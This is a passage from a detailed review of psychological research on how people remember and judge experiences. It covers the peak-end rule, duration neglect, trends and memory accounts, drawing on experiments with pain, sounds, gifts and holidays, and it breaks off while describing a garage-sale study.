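The asymmetry may also help explain why people tend to remember unpleasant feelings as stronger or more frequent than they reported at the time. On a scale from 0 to 4, the adults' daily reports of negative feelings averaged 0.19, but their weekly summaries averaged 0.36. For positive feelings the two averages were almost the same, at 2.74 and 2.77. Extra weight on the worst day raises a summary above the daily average, whereas extra weight on the last day can raise or lower it, depending on how that day went. Extra weight on the most intense day cannot be the whole explanation,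 though, because the students also slightly overestimated their positive feelings, without giving their best day any detectable weight.

### One gift or two

If endings matter for pleasant experiences, adding something mildly pleasant to the end of something very pleasant should make the whole seem worse. Do, Rupert and Wolford reported this effect in 2008. They gave children trick-or-treating at Halloween a chocolate bar, some less popular bubblegum, or some combination of the two. Children who got the chocolate and then the gum were less happy with their sweets than those who got only the chocolate. In a similar experiment, students were less satisfied with an excellent DVD followed by an average one than with the excellent DVD alone.

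Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to repeat the finding with 988 people aged 2 to 97. They had reason to doubt the size of the original effect. The difference among the trick-or-treaters was 1.35 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, and the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. When a small experiment produces a significant result, it often exaggerates the effect.

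The first two experiments used a Mars bar as the better gift and a lollipop as the lesser one. The third used small toys, which differed in appeal only for the children aged 8 to 15, who preferred three magnetic rocks to a wooden craft stick. Everyone rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale of smiling faces. The last column gives the peak-end rule's predicted rating for the pair, halfway between the ratings of the two gifts on their own.

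| Average satisfaction | Better gift alone | Lesser gift alone | Better, then lesser | Peak-end prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets, all ages | 5.72 | 4.53 | 5.76 | 5.13 |
| Sweets, students | 6.02 | 5.08 | 5.90 | 5.55 |
| Toys, ages 8 to 15 | 6.04 | 3.70 | 5.50 | 4.87 |

In the first and largest experiment, the lollipop did not spoil the Mars bar at all. The margin of error was small enough to exclude a drop as large as the rule predicts. Mah and Bernstein calculated that the data shifted the odds by a factor of 12 towards the rule not applying.

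The other two experiments are less decisive. Among the students, the drop was tiny, but the group was too small to rule out a drop of the predicted size. Among the older children, satisfaction fell by about half a point when they received the craft stick after the rocks, though this could have been chance. It fell slightly more when the craft stick came first and the rocks last, which the peak-end rule doesn't predict, because the rocks are then both the peak and the end. Across all three experiments, the evidence was about eight to one against the rule.

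These results don't support the idea that people add up pleasures, either. If they did, two gifts should have made them happier than one, but the second gift didn't reliably increase satisfaction. People may have judged what they were given by its best item.

A gift is also an unusual case for a rule about remembered experience. People rated the gifts straight away, before eating the sweets or playing with the toys, so they had little to remember. Mah and Bernstein accept that the rule may still apply to longer pleasures. They cite studies that found peak-end effects in judgments of pleasant lessons and pieces of music, and another, by Rode, Rozin and Durlach (2007), that found little or no effect in judgments of enjoyable meals.

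### Holidays, stories and labour

Holidays last longer than gifts or lessons, and their good and bad parts are more varied. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) studied students who took holidays of about a week, and Mah and Bernstein list the study among those that found little or no peak-end effect. Geng and colleagues (2013) found that peaks and endings did predict how people remembered a holiday, at least for the first few weeks. But as Scharbert and colleagues point out, Geng's group did not take the average experience into account, so its results can't show that peaks and endings had extra weight.

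A mixed experience may have no clear peak. The peak of a painful procedure is its worst moment, but a holiday has a best day and a worst day, and either could be more intense. Miron-Shatz (2009) combined positive and negative feelings into one scale and found that people's summaries were related to their lowest point but not to their highest or last. Ganzach and Yaor tried the same approach on their own data. Among the students, the worst day had a weight of 0.29 and the best day only 0.07. Among the adults, a worse low point went with a slightly better summary. Ganzach and Yaor concluded that such results make little sense unless researchers separate positive from negative feelings.

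In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) tested a mixed experience in the laboratory by showing 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. The viewer plays an android that two scientists have just brought to life. The scientists are delighted at first, but then one attacks the other and pulls out the viewer's plug. Afterwards, the students retold the story, and the researchers used each retelling to divide the film into episodes. The students rated how positive or negative and how aroused they had felt during each episode. They also rated the whole film, immediately and again a week later.

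The average rating over the whole film predicted the students' summaries better than the peak and the end did. This is a problem for the rule, since the film had an obvious high point and a grim ending that should have been easy to remember. The typical student's best episode scored 7.3, the worst 2.4 and the last 3.8.

The peak-end score was worse than the average of all episodes at predicting which students would rate the film higher than others, but it came closer to the typical overall rating. Immediately after the film, the students rated it about 5.9 overall. Their episode ratings averaged 4.9, while the peak-end score, the average of the best and last episodes, was 5.5. The students may also have been rating how much they liked the film, and people can enjoy a story that ends badly.

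The sample was also small for comparing so many possible predictors, and the students rated the episodes from memory after the film had ended. Strijbosch and colleagues made a second version of the film with a longer and more violent attack, hoping to produce stronger peaks, but it didn't change the ratings. Their conclusion that the rule doesn't extend to lifelike experiences is therefore broader than one film can support.

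The peak-end rule can hold even for an experience as long and emotionally complicated as childbirth. Chajut and colleagues (2014) studied women's memories of labour pain, and Strijbosch and colleagues report that the peak, the end and the average of the two all had predictive value. Pain is only one part of giving birth, however, so a woman's memory of her pain might follow the rule even if her memory of the whole birth does not.

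### When the rule predicts well

How well the peak-end rule works depends on what a researcher uses it for. In many settings, a researcher who knows only how people felt at the peak and at the end can make a fair guess at their overall rating of an experience, because these two moments contain much of the information in the average of their feelings during it.

The rule has a narrower range when it is read as a claim that peaks and endings have extra weight. The evidence is best for short, continuous episodes with a single kind of feeling, especially pain, and for endings that differ noticeably from what came before. For a whole week's feelings, at most half of the rule seems to hold, with the worst day standing out in memories of bad feelings and the last day in memories of good ones. The rule adds least when an experience mixes pleasure with distress, when it is very brief, or when people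 are asked how they felt on average.

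## Averages, trends and duration as rival explanations

The peak-end rule is one of several rules people might follow when they judge an experience. The table gives the main candidates for an episode with ratings u₁, u₂, …, uₙ at equal intervals. M is the mean rating, P the peak, E the final rating and T the length of the episode. Researchers estimate the constants a, b, c and d from data.

| Model | Summary judgment |
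|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ |
| Mean | M = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n |
| Peak-end | (P + E) / 2 |
| Mean plus slope | a + bM + c(uₙ − uₙ₋₁) |
| Peak, end and duration | a + bP + cE + dT |

The sum and the last model both give weight to duration, but in different ways. For a steady pain, the sum is intensity multiplied by length, so an extra minute of severe pain adds much more than an extra minute of mild pain. In the last model, an extra minute always adds the same amount, d, however bad the pain is. A person who judged this way would be as keen to shorten a 10-volt electric shock as a 110-volt one.

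### What an added moment can show

Violations of temporal monotonicity, such as the preference for the longer cold-water trial, are the most striking results in this research. They rule out the sum of momentary pain as the basis for people's judgments, but the mean predicts many of them, as the peak-end rule does. The mean falls whenever the added moment is milder than the average, so adding a 4 to the pain ratings 2-5-8 lowers it from 5 to 4.75.

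Whether mean discomfort explains the cold-water choices depends on how quickly the students' discomfort built up. Suppose it stayed at 8.4 throughout the first minute, then fell steadily to 5.7 as the water warmed. The mean would be 8.4 for the short trial and about 8.0 for the long one, so people who judged by the mean would choose the long trial. But if discomfort had climbed steadily from zero to 8.4 during the first minute, the means would be 4.2 and about 5.2, and they would choose the short trial. The peak-end rule favours the long trial in both cases.

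Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, point out that choosing a longer, more painful episode doesn't prove that people neglect duration. They imagine someone who adds up all the pain and then adds the final slope, the change from the second-last rating to the last. For the series 2-5-8, this person's score is 15 + 3 = 18. For 2-5-8-4, it is 19 − 4 = 15. The person counts every minute and still judges the longer episode less bad, because the fall in the final slope, from 3 to −4, outweighs the 4 points of extra pain.

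Kahneman accepted this point. The 11 cold-water students who felt little or no relief provide better evidence about duration, because their final slope was close to zero and they still split almost evenly.

### Series that separate the rules

A better test compares episodes that score equally under one rule but differently under another. All four series in this table have the same length, sum and mean.

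| Pain ratings | Sum | Mean | Peak-end | Final slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-8-1-6 | 16 | 4 | 7 | +5 |
| 4-5-4-3 | 16 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| 8-1-2-5 | 16 | 4 | 6.5 | +3 |
| 5-4-2-5 | 16 | 4 | 5 | +3 |

People who judge by the mean should find 1-8-1-6 and 4-5-4-3 equally bad, while people who follow the peak-end rule should find 1-8-1-6 much worse. But this pair can't distinguish the peak-end rule from a rule that combines the mean and slope, because 1-8-1-6 also ends with a sharp rise.

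The series 8-1-2-5 and 5-4-2-5 are more useful for that purpose. They have the same mean and the same final slope, but 8-1-2-5 has the higher peak. Someone who cares about the trend over the whole episode might even prefer 8-1-2-5, because it ends better than it began.

Such a test also assumes that ratings are proportional to pain. If a rating of 8 stands for more than twice as much pain as a rating of 4, the series containing an 8 may have the higher true average. A person could then judge that series worse without giving the peak any extra weight.

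Pairs like these are rare in everyday experience because of the two conditions that Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008) identified: people differ in how strongly they react, and feelings persist from one moment to the next.

Under the first condition, for example, one viewer might rate three moments of a film 2, 4 and 3, while another, who reacts twice as strongly, rates them 4, 8 and 6. The second viewer has twice the mean (6 against 3) and twice the peak-end score (7 against 3.5). Across many such viewers, the two measures would rise and fall together.

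The persistence of feelings has a similar effect. A person in severe pain at one moment is usually in considerable pain just before and after it, so a high peak comes with a high average. The final moment likewise resembles the moments leading up to it. The peak, end and average differ more when ratings jump about, as in 1-8-1-6, but feelings seldom change so abruptly.

Cojuharenco and Ryvkin used data from earlier studies to estimate the strength of both conditions and found that peak-end scores and averages were highly associated in practice. This overlap makes the peak-end rule less harmful to people who use it, because they will often choose the experience that was better on average.

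### Rising and falling sequences

Other explanations focus on change. Hsee and Abelson (1991) proposed that people's satisfaction depends on both the level of an outcome and its velocity, meaning how fast it is improving or getting worse. On this view, a student who has climbed to the middle of the class may be happier than one who has slipped to the same rank. With Peter Salovey, they later argued that changes in velocity matter too.

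Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) studied what people want from sequences they have not yet experienced. When asked to plan visits to an annoying aunt and a good friend, most people wanted to see the aunt first. If people discounted the future, as economists usually assume, they would see the friend first and put off the aunt. Loewenstein and Prelec also found that people care about how evenly the good and bad parts of a sequence are spread over time.

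A preference for sequences that improve is easily confused with a memory that favours them. Someone planning the two visits has no memory of them to distort. They may want to get the visit to the aunt over with and look forward to seeing the friend, and they might later remember both visits accurately. Another person might have no preference about the order beforehand but remember the sequence more fondly if it ended well.

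Preferences stated in advance are also harder to dismiss as mistakes. Ariely and Loewenstein note that people often don't add up utility when they choose between future sequences, and that they don't change their minds when someone explains the reasoning for doing so. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) found this kind of persistence in a study of whether workers prefer wages that rise over time.

### Heat and pressure

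Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, studied how trends affect people's memory of two kinds of pain. In his first experiment, he applied a heated probe to the forearms of 20 volunteers for 10 or 14 seconds at a time. The temperature either stayed constant or moved between 45 and 48 °C in one of eight patterns. After each trial, the volunteers rated the overall pain from 0 to 100. Ariely rescaled each person's ratings to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 to make them comparable across people who used the scale differently.

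The eight patterns formed four pairs. The two patterns in each pair had about the same total heat, but one finished at 48 °C and the other at 45 °C.

| Pattern | Average rating, ending at 48 °C | Average rating, ending at 45 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Hot for half the time, changing for half | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| Changing steadily throughout | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| Changing direction in the middle | 54.7 | 48.9 |
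| Cooler for half the time, changing for half | 54.2 | 38.5 |

In every pair, people remembered the pattern with the hot ending as more painful, by about 10 points on average. If they had judged by total or average heat, they should have rated both patterns about the same.

The peak-end rule does better, but it does not explain the whole table. Every pattern reached 48 °C at some point, so the rule, applied to the temperatures, predicts no differences within a column. Ratings for the hot endings lie within about 4 points of each other, but those for the cooler endings vary by 14 points, from 52.8 for the pattern with the most heat to 38.5 for the one with the least. People therefore seem to have taken some account of the rest of the episode, although temperature is only a rough guide to the pain they felt at each moment.

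Ariely acknowledged that the experiment could not separate a bad ending from a worsening trend, because the patterns that ended hot had also been getting hotter. In his second experiment, a vice hidden behind a curtain pressed on one finger of each of 40 volunteers, starting from the pressure at which that person first felt pain. There were three constant pressures and four changing ones, each lasting 10, 20 or 40 seconds.

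In one block of trials, the volunteers moved a cursor throughout to report their pain. In the other, they gave only an overall rating afterwards. Ariely found that reporting pain moment by moment changed the overall rating. Without the cursor, people rated steadily rising pressure at 58.9 and steadily falling pressure at 48.3. With the cursor, the gap shrank from nearly 11 points to less than 4. Duration also affected the overall ratings less when people used the cursor. They seemed to pull their overall ratings towards the average of the moment-by-moment ratings they had just given.

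Earlier studies had found little harm from asking for ratings during an experience, but in Ariely's experiment the request made people's summaries look more like averages. This makes it harder to compare the rules. The direction of the effect also weakens the case against the peak-end rule somewhat, because it suggests that giving ratings with a dial or cursor may sometimes hide the influence of trends and endings.

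Ariely then fitted two models to the summaries. One used only the time a person had spent at each level of pain, ignoring the order:

summary = C + b₀T₀ + b₁T₁ + … + b₂₀T₂₀,

where C is a constant, T₀ to T₂₀ are the times spent at each of the 21 points on the pain scale, and b₀ to b₂₀ are their weights. The other model used features of the pattern:

summary = C + b₁(peak) + b₂(end) + b₃(mean) + b₄(improvement) + b₅(duration) + b₆(slope in the first half) + b₇(slope in the second half).

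The model based on features explained 68% of the variation in the summaries when people used the cursor, and 38% when they did not. The model based on time spent at each pain level explained 46% and 16%. It did no better when Ariely grouped the pain levels so that both models had the same number of predictors. The order of the moments therefore helped explain variation in the summaries that the total time at each level could not.

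The weights in the time-only model also fit poorly with the idea that people add up pain. If they did, time spent at any level above zero should have made the whole trial seem more painful. With the cursor, time at ratings up to 30 made people judge the trial as less painful, and only time at ratings of 60 or more reliably made them judge it as more painful. Averaging predicts this pattern, because mild moments lower the average.

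In the feature-based model, the slope in the second half had the largest weight, and Ariely concluded that the rate of change near the end mattered most. However, slope, peak, end and mean overlapped a great deal across only seven patterns, so their separate weights are hard to trust. Without the cursor, for example, the mean had a negative weight, which, taken literally, would imply that a higher average made a trial less painful. The peak's weight was smaller than the slope's but was estimated more precisely.

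Ariely and Carmon (2000) called trend and similar features gestalt characteristics, meaning that they belong to the whole pattern rather than to any one moment. But the pattern has to belong to a single episode. When Ariely asked the volunteers to rate the pain of the entire pressure experiment, their answers were related to the average of their ratings but not to the order of the trials. He had only one such answer from each person, so he could easily have missed a weak effect of order. Still, few people would expect separate events, such as a painful visit to the doctor and dinner that evening, to form one pattern.

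### Does the last moment count for more because it is last?

The effect of an ending could come entirely from trend, or from something else that tends to happen at the end. Tully and Meyvis (2016) tested this in a series of experiments. They reproduced results that fit the usual claim about endings, then presented evidence that other processes produced those results. They concluded that people do not give an episode disproportionate weight simply because it comes last.

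Their conclusion is compatible with the finding that a gentler ending improves a memory. The end of a painful procedure may stand out because it brings relief, because it contrasts with what came before or because it changes the average. To isolate the effect of position, a researcher has to move the same moment to different places in an episode without changing the trend or the contrast, which is difficult. Ariely's hot endings, for instance, always came at the end of a rise in temperature or of a hot period that followed one.

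For some practical purposes, position matters less than the dispute about mechanisms suggests. A doctor who makes the last three minutes of a procedure gentler changes the ending, the trend and the average. But which explanation is right affects what else would work. A brief pause in the middle might also help if people remember relief, but it would not if only the final moments have extra weight.

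### When length counts

Schreiber and Kahneman (2000) found that duration can have a substantial effect. They played people unpleasant sounds of different lengths and patterns, and people judged the longer sounds to be worse. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for the loudest and final moments. However, it was additive, meaning that lengthening a sound made people's judgments worse by an amount that did not depend on how unpleasant the sound was. If people had been summing the unpleasantness over time, extra length would have mattered more for the more unpleasant sounds.

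The same people could still prefer more unpleasantness to less. Schreiber and Kahneman had them choose between pairs of sounds that were identical except that one continued with a milder stretch of noise. For several pairs, most people chose the longer sound.

Results may differ across studies because people notice time more when something is changing. In Ariely's heat experiment, lengthening trials from 10 to 14 seconds did not reliably change ratings of a constant temperature, except at 45 °C, where some people may have felt only warmth at first. When the temperature changed, the longer trials were slightly more painful. With finger pressure, lengthening trials from 10 to 40 seconds added 5.5 points to ratings of changing pain but only 2.4 to ratings of constant pain. Ariely suggested that people adapt to constant pain or have a poorer sense of how long it lasts.

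Ariely and Loewenstein investigated another explanation, that how much duration matters depends on what researchers ask people to do. They ran four experiments with the same 27 sounds, which resembled a high-pitched scream. Each sound had one of nine patterns of loudness and lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. In one experiment, people answered the question "Overall, how annoying was it?" after each sound. In another, they named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. In the other two, people first learned a standard 15-second sound by hearing it eight times. They then rated each new sound against the standard in one experiment, and chose which of the two they would rather hear again in the other.

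The table shows the weight of each feature in people's answers. For every experiment, Ariely and Loewenstein fitted one model with peak, end and duration, and another with mean, final slope and duration.

| | Separate rating | Payment | Rating against standard | Choice against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| End | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Duration | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
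| Variance explained | 63% | 52% | 65% | 56% |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Final slope | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Duration | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Variance explained | 61% | 51% | 64% | 60% |

Duration had much less weight in the separate ratings than in the other three tasks, where it mattered about as much as the end did. Adding either a decision or a standard of comparison increased duration's weight, and adding both did not clearly increase it further. The preference for sounds that improved towards the end remained strong in all four experiments.

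The results do not clearly favor either peak-end or mean plus slope. The peak-end version explained more of the variance in three experiments and the mean-plus-slope version explained more in the fourth, but the differences were small. Even though the researchers had designed the sounds themselves, the two rules made very similar predictions. The weight of each feature also depends on its range, so duration would probably have looked more important if the longest sound had lasted two minutes.

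Ariely and Loewenstein gave two reasons why a separate rating might leave duration out. The first comes from ordinary conversation. Someone who asks a colleague about a trip to the Grand Canyon usually wants to know whether it is worth visiting, and can decide separately how long to stay. The helpful answer therefore describes the quality of a typical day. "Wonderful" would be misleading if the colleague meant two weeks of days that were only slightly better than average. Participants in an experiment may interpret a question about overall annoyance in the same way. Asking for a total would not necessarily solve the problem, because people are not used to adding up pain, just as they would struggle to state the total volume of a rock concert.

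The second reason is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. In an experiment by Hsee (1996), people said what salary they would offer job candidates, one of whom had better grades and the other more experience with a programming language. People who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with better grades. People who saw both offered more to the experienced programmer, because the comparison showed them how much experience counted as a lot. People may find it just as hard to judge whether a 15-second noise is long or short until they have another noise to compare it with.

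Morewedge and colleagues (2009) took up this idea and argued that people already have a standard for judging familiar experiences. Their participants took account of the length of familiar experiences even when judging each one on its own, but not of the length of unfamiliar ones. Participants were sensitive to the length of an unfamiliar noise only if the researchers labeled it as something familiar, a telephone ring. Duration neglect may therefore have less to do with time in particular than with how people treat any quantity they have trouble evaluating.

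### Kahneman's reply

Kahneman wrote a response to these experiments, and Ariely and Loewenstein replied. All three worried that the exchange exaggerated their differences, so they replaced it with a joint paper, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*. They agreed that people notice duration when something draws their attention to it, and that it may be the main thing they remember about labour pain or a commute. They also agreed that the most important feature of many experiences is what gave them meaning, such as a marriage proposal on a holiday or the discovery of a polyp during a colonoscopy. None of the models in the table includes this feature.

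Kahneman objected mainly to the factorial design of Ariely and Loewenstein's experiments, in which each person heard every pattern at every length. After a few trials, anyone would notice that length varied. But Kahneman argued that life "is not structured as a factorial design". People normally evaluate events one at a time and store those evaluations, so anything that didn't affect the evaluation will have little effect on a later choice based on it.

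This is a strong objection to treating the weights of around 0.3 as typical of everyday life. However, it does not explain why the weight was lower in the separate ratings, since those participants also heard all 27 sounds. The design may have made duration more noticeable in every experiment, while the task determined how much people relied on it.

Kahneman also denied that duration neglect was only a product of rating questions. He cited the film study in which viewers who ranked the clips for a future videotape showed the same pattern as viewers who rated them. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that the viewers had not made choices for themselves. The viewers, they argued, might have assumed that the experimenters wanted to know how unpleasant each clip was on average and would decide on its length separately. Kahneman thought this reading of the instructions was strained, because the viewers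 did not know that the clips existed in different lengths.

His other evidence came from an unpublished part of the 1996 colonoscopy study. About a month after the procedure, the researchers asked 89 patients whether they would choose a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray if they had to have one of the two. The patients' choices correlated at only 0.01 with the length of their colonoscopy. There was weak evidence that peak and final pain affected the choices, but these explained less than 4% of the variance.

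Ariely and Loewenstein objected that only 17% of the patients had received no drugs, and that sedatives can disturb the sense of time. They added that most patients were probably unfamiliar with the stomach X-ray, so they could not compare its length with that of the colonoscopy. Kahneman answered that the patients had been alert enough to report an average peak pain of 7.7 out of 10, and that being asked for a rating every minute should have kept them aware of time. Duration also had no apparent effect among the few patients who had taken no drugs. These points weaken the sedation objection, but the hypothetical question is still a poor test of what people care about, because even peak and end pain had almost no relation to the answers.

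They also disagreed about how often a summary that leaves out duration misleads people. Ariely and Loewenstein thought such a summary is usually the most useful one to keep. A person who remembers how unpleasant a treatment was per minute can combine this with the expected length of the next one, whereas a person who remembers only a total would first have to remove the effect of the old length. They argued that leaving out duration causes trouble only when people don't know how long the next experience will last, can't control its length, and could have predicted it from the length of the last one. They doubted that colonoscopies meet the final condition, because the four experts they consulted thought the length of one examination does little to predict the length of the same patient's next.

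Kahneman agreed that people store something like a typical moment of an episode and keep its length separately. But he thought their feelings attach to the typical moment, and that people choose based on these feelings unless something reminds them of the length. They may know how long an experience lasted and still not use the information, as at least some of the students who chose the longer cold-water trial must have done.

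## The memory processes behind summary judgments

The peak-end rule and its rivals relate the moments of an experience to the later judgment, but they leave out the memory processes that connect the two. A person takes in each moment and stores some trace of it. To judge the experience later, they retrieve part of what they stored and combine it into one answer. Some people also form an impression during the experience and may simply report that impression afterwards. A bias towards peaks or endings could enter at any of these steps.

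A short delay between the experience and the judgment helps distinguish these accounts. The table gives the prediction of each account in its simplest form.

| Account | Where the bias arises | Effect of a short delay |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Storage: a few moments stand for the whole | None, unless a stored moment fades |
| Personal meaning | Storage and combination: moments that matter to the person count for more | None |
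| Running estimate | During the experience: each new moment shifts the impression so far | None, because the judgment already exists |
| Accessibility | Retrieval: recent and distinctive moments come to mind more easily | The ending loses influence |

### Snapshots and their meaning

Fredrickson and Kahneman proposed that people remember an episode as a few snapshots rather than a continuous film, and judge it by averaging how the snapshots feel. This explains duration neglect, because a snapshot doesn't show how long the moment lasted. Explaining the peak-end rule requires a further assumption about which moments people keep, because if they kept typical ones, their judgments would follow the average of the whole episode.

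In 2000, Fredrickson suggested that people give most weight to the moments from which they learn something about themselves. A patient learns from the worst moment of a medical procedure how much pain they would have to bear to go through it again, and knows only at the end that nothing worse is coming. On this view, peaks and endings matter because they usually provide this kind of information, and another moment could outweigh both if it meant more to the person. The idea fits the example of a marriage proposal on a holiday, but Fredrickson offered it as a hypothesis for future work. To test it, researchers would have to measure what each moment meant to people as well as how it felt.

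### Impressions formed along the way

A person who updates an impression after every moment can show an end effect without retrieving anything. The simplest rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest moment − old estimate),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the latest moment has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on back. For the pain ratings 2-5-8, someone who starts from the first rating moves to 3.5 and then to 5.75. A further rating of 4 brings the estimate down to 4.875, so the person judges the longer episode less bad.

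Hastie and Park (1986) argued that people who know they will have to give a judgment form it as they take in the information. In one of their experiments, participants heard a five-minute conversation, judged whether one of the speakers was suitable for a job and recalled what they could. Hastie and Park concluded that what people remember should predict their judgment only when the request for a judgment is unexpected, because they must then rely on memory alone.

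### Moments that come to mind easily

According to the accessibility account, the bias arises at retrieval. People tend to remember the last items in a series well (the recency effect), along with items that stand out. If the memories that come to mind first influence a judgment most, endings and peaks will have extra weight.

Montgomery and Unnava (2009), in *Temporal Sequence Effects*, argued that this one principle could explain both why peaks matter and why people prefer sequences that improve. In their first study, as Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, people read about a holiday whose incidents, from a bad sunburn to discovering an enjoyable festival, either improved or got worse. People who rated the holiday immediately preferred the improving version. After a delay, people remembered less of the later part and preferred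 the version that got worse.

A judgment made during the reading would not have reversed in this way. But the participants rated only one holiday and didn't know exactly what the researchers would ask, and Hastie and Park expected memory to matter under those conditions.

Aldrovandi and colleagues therefore told their participants about the rating in advance. In their first experiment, 38 people saw six-word lists, one word at a time, and rated the pleasantness of each list from 0 to 100. Some lists contained only neutral words, while others had one strongly negative word at the beginning, middle or end. After each rating, people typed the two words that came to mind most readily, followed by any others they remembered.

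People recalled the negative word better when it came first or last in a list than when it came in the middle, and they also rated those lists as less pleasant. Psychologists call the advantage of early words a primacy effect, and the peak-end rule does not account for it.

The researchers also compared how people rated lists when they recalled the negative word and when they did not. The table gives average ratings relative to neutral lists or stories, so a minus sign means less pleasant than neutral.

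| Experiment | Negative item recalled | Negative item not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | −15.7 | −8.5 |
| Word lists, surprise memory test | −10.3 | 0.3 |
| Word lists, some with a delay | −11.7 | −5.9 |
| Stories told in slides | −23.5 | −14.7 |

In each experiment, people gave lower ratings when they recalled the negative item, and in general the earlier they recalled it, the lower the rating. In the experiment with a surprise memory test, 113 people rated four lists and had to recall words only from the last. The surprise matters because people who expect a test might rehearse the words and then use them in the rating.

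Such a correlation could arise even if memory plays no part in the rating, because a word that someone finds especially horrible may both lower the rating and stick in memory. The third experiment addressed this by disrupting memory after the list had ended. On half of the trials, people were distracted before the rating by spending 10 seconds typing every second letter of the alphabet from a given starting point. After this distraction, they recalled a negative word at the end of the list less often and rated the list as more pleasant. The delay had no reliable effect for lists with the negative word at the beginning or in the middle.

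This is the best evidence for a bias at retrieval, because people who had settled their judgment by the last word would have had no reason to change it in the next 10 seconds. The impression formed along the way may still contribute. In three of the four experiments, people rated lists or stories with a negative item below neutral ones even when they did not recall the item. The item may have already affected their impression, or come to mind during the rating but not afterwards. Aldrovandi and colleagues left open whether people judge from memory alone or start with an impression and adjust it by what they remember.

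In the fourth experiment, 74 people watched short stories told in six slides with spoken sentences. Only a negative ending had extra influence, and people also recalled negative endings best. The researchers suggested that people repeat unrelated words to themselves, which helps them remember the first ones most, but follow a story for its gist. *Making judgments in a two-sequence cue environment* (2009) gives some support to the idea that rehearsal protects early items. Shoppers who saw two pieces of information about a product gave more weight to the first, but when a distraction stopped them from rehearsing it, the second had more influence.

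### Endings that fade within seconds

Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues (2025), in *All's Eco‐Friendly That Ends Eco‐Friendly (If Remembered as Such)*, studied a judgment that involves little feeling. People went through imaginary shopping trips of three to seven steps and rated how environmentally friendly each trip had been from 1 to 9. Most of the food had a yellow label for middling environmental impact, and most trips also included one step with a green or a red label. Green labels raised the rating and red labels lowered it, and both effects were larger when the label came at the end of a trip than at the beginning.

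In the first experiment, 32 people sometimes had to solve an arithmetic problem after each choice of food. The end effect was about as large with the problems as without them. In the second, 60 people sometimes had to add up numbers once, between the last choice and the rating. The end effect shrank or disappeared when they did.

The researchers explain the contrast by how distinct the last item is in time. Suppose it appeared 2 seconds ago and the one before it 4 seconds ago. The older item is twice as far back, so the two are easy to tell apart. After another 20 seconds they are 22 and 24 seconds back, and the last item hardly stands out. When people do arithmetic after every item, the items are spaced further apart. The last two might then be perhaps 7 and 14 seconds back, so the older one is still twice as far back.

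The next two experiments tested memory directly by asking people to recall the colours of particular labels. Without a delay, people remembered a coloured label best when it came last. With a delay, this advantage disappeared and the end effect in the ratings was no longer significant. However, when Sörqvist and colleagues compared the two groups' ratings, the end effects differed by no more than chance could easily produce. The second experiment is therefore good evidence that a delay weakens the end effect, but the evidence that it does so through memory is weaker.

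### When recalled moments are not enough

Theories of choice often go further than the accessibility account. Under episodic sampling, a person deciding whether to repeat an experience recalls a few past occasions and judges by their average. *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation* (Mason, Brown and colleagues, 2023) tested this with numbers, so that what people saw, recalled and judged could be compared on one scale.

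On each of 32 trials, people saw seven two-digit numbers representing amounts in a made-up currency. They had 15 seconds to recall as many as they could. They also bid for another number from the same source, under rules that made it best to bid exactly what they thought it was worth. They bid before recalling the numbers half of the time and afterwards the other half.

The average of all seven numbers predicted the bids far better than the average of the numbers people recalled, and better than a running estimate that gave extra weight to recent numbers. The recalled numbers predicted better only when people had recalled them just before bidding, and recalling them may have acted like seeing them again. Of the 33 people who completed every trial, 4 relied mainly on recalled numbers, 6 on the full set and 23 on some mixture of the two.

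Most of these people evidently knew more about the average than they could have worked out from the items they recalled. Mason and colleagues point to evidence that people can quickly take in the average of a set without remembering its members. This is a serious problem for theories in which a judgment consists only of retrieved episodes, but less of a problem for the accessibility account, because an item that comes easily to mind could still adjust an impression of the average. The task also favoured averaging, since the bidding rules rewarded an accurate average and a 92 among two-digit numbers doesn't stand out as a moment of severe pain does.

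Vestergaard and Schultz studied sequences of coins instead of written numbers. In experiments published in 2015, they found that people often chose a sequence of growing rewards over a declining one that was worth more. They attributed these choices to leaky integration, a running total in which earlier rewards gradually count for less. In 2020 they reported brain scans of 27 men who made choices of this kind. Activity in the amygdala tracked the total value of a sequence accurately, while activity in the anterior insula tracked a penalty for decline. The penalty signal was stronger in the men who chose badly.

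If that reading is correct, the men's brains held accurate information about the whole sequence, and the bias arose at the last step, when the penalty for decline was combined with the total. The scans alone can't establish this, because the sample was small and brain activity that rises and falls with a quantity in a model may not cause the choice.

### First impressions at the garage sale

The studies so far disagree about where the bias arises, but most found that endings matter, at least at first. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, got a different result in nine studies with 569 people. Participants unpacked boxes from an imaginary garage sale, in which each object had a value. According to Duke Today's *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it* (2024), each box held 20 items, mostly cheap ones such as an old alarm clock, and a few better ones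 such as a nice lamp. Participants earned real money based on the boxes they chose.

Every box had the same total value. The valuable objects came in a cluster at the beginning, middle or end of some boxes and were spread evenly through others. The peak-end rule favours a box with its valuable objects at the end, because it ends better than the others and its best object is worth about as much as theirs.

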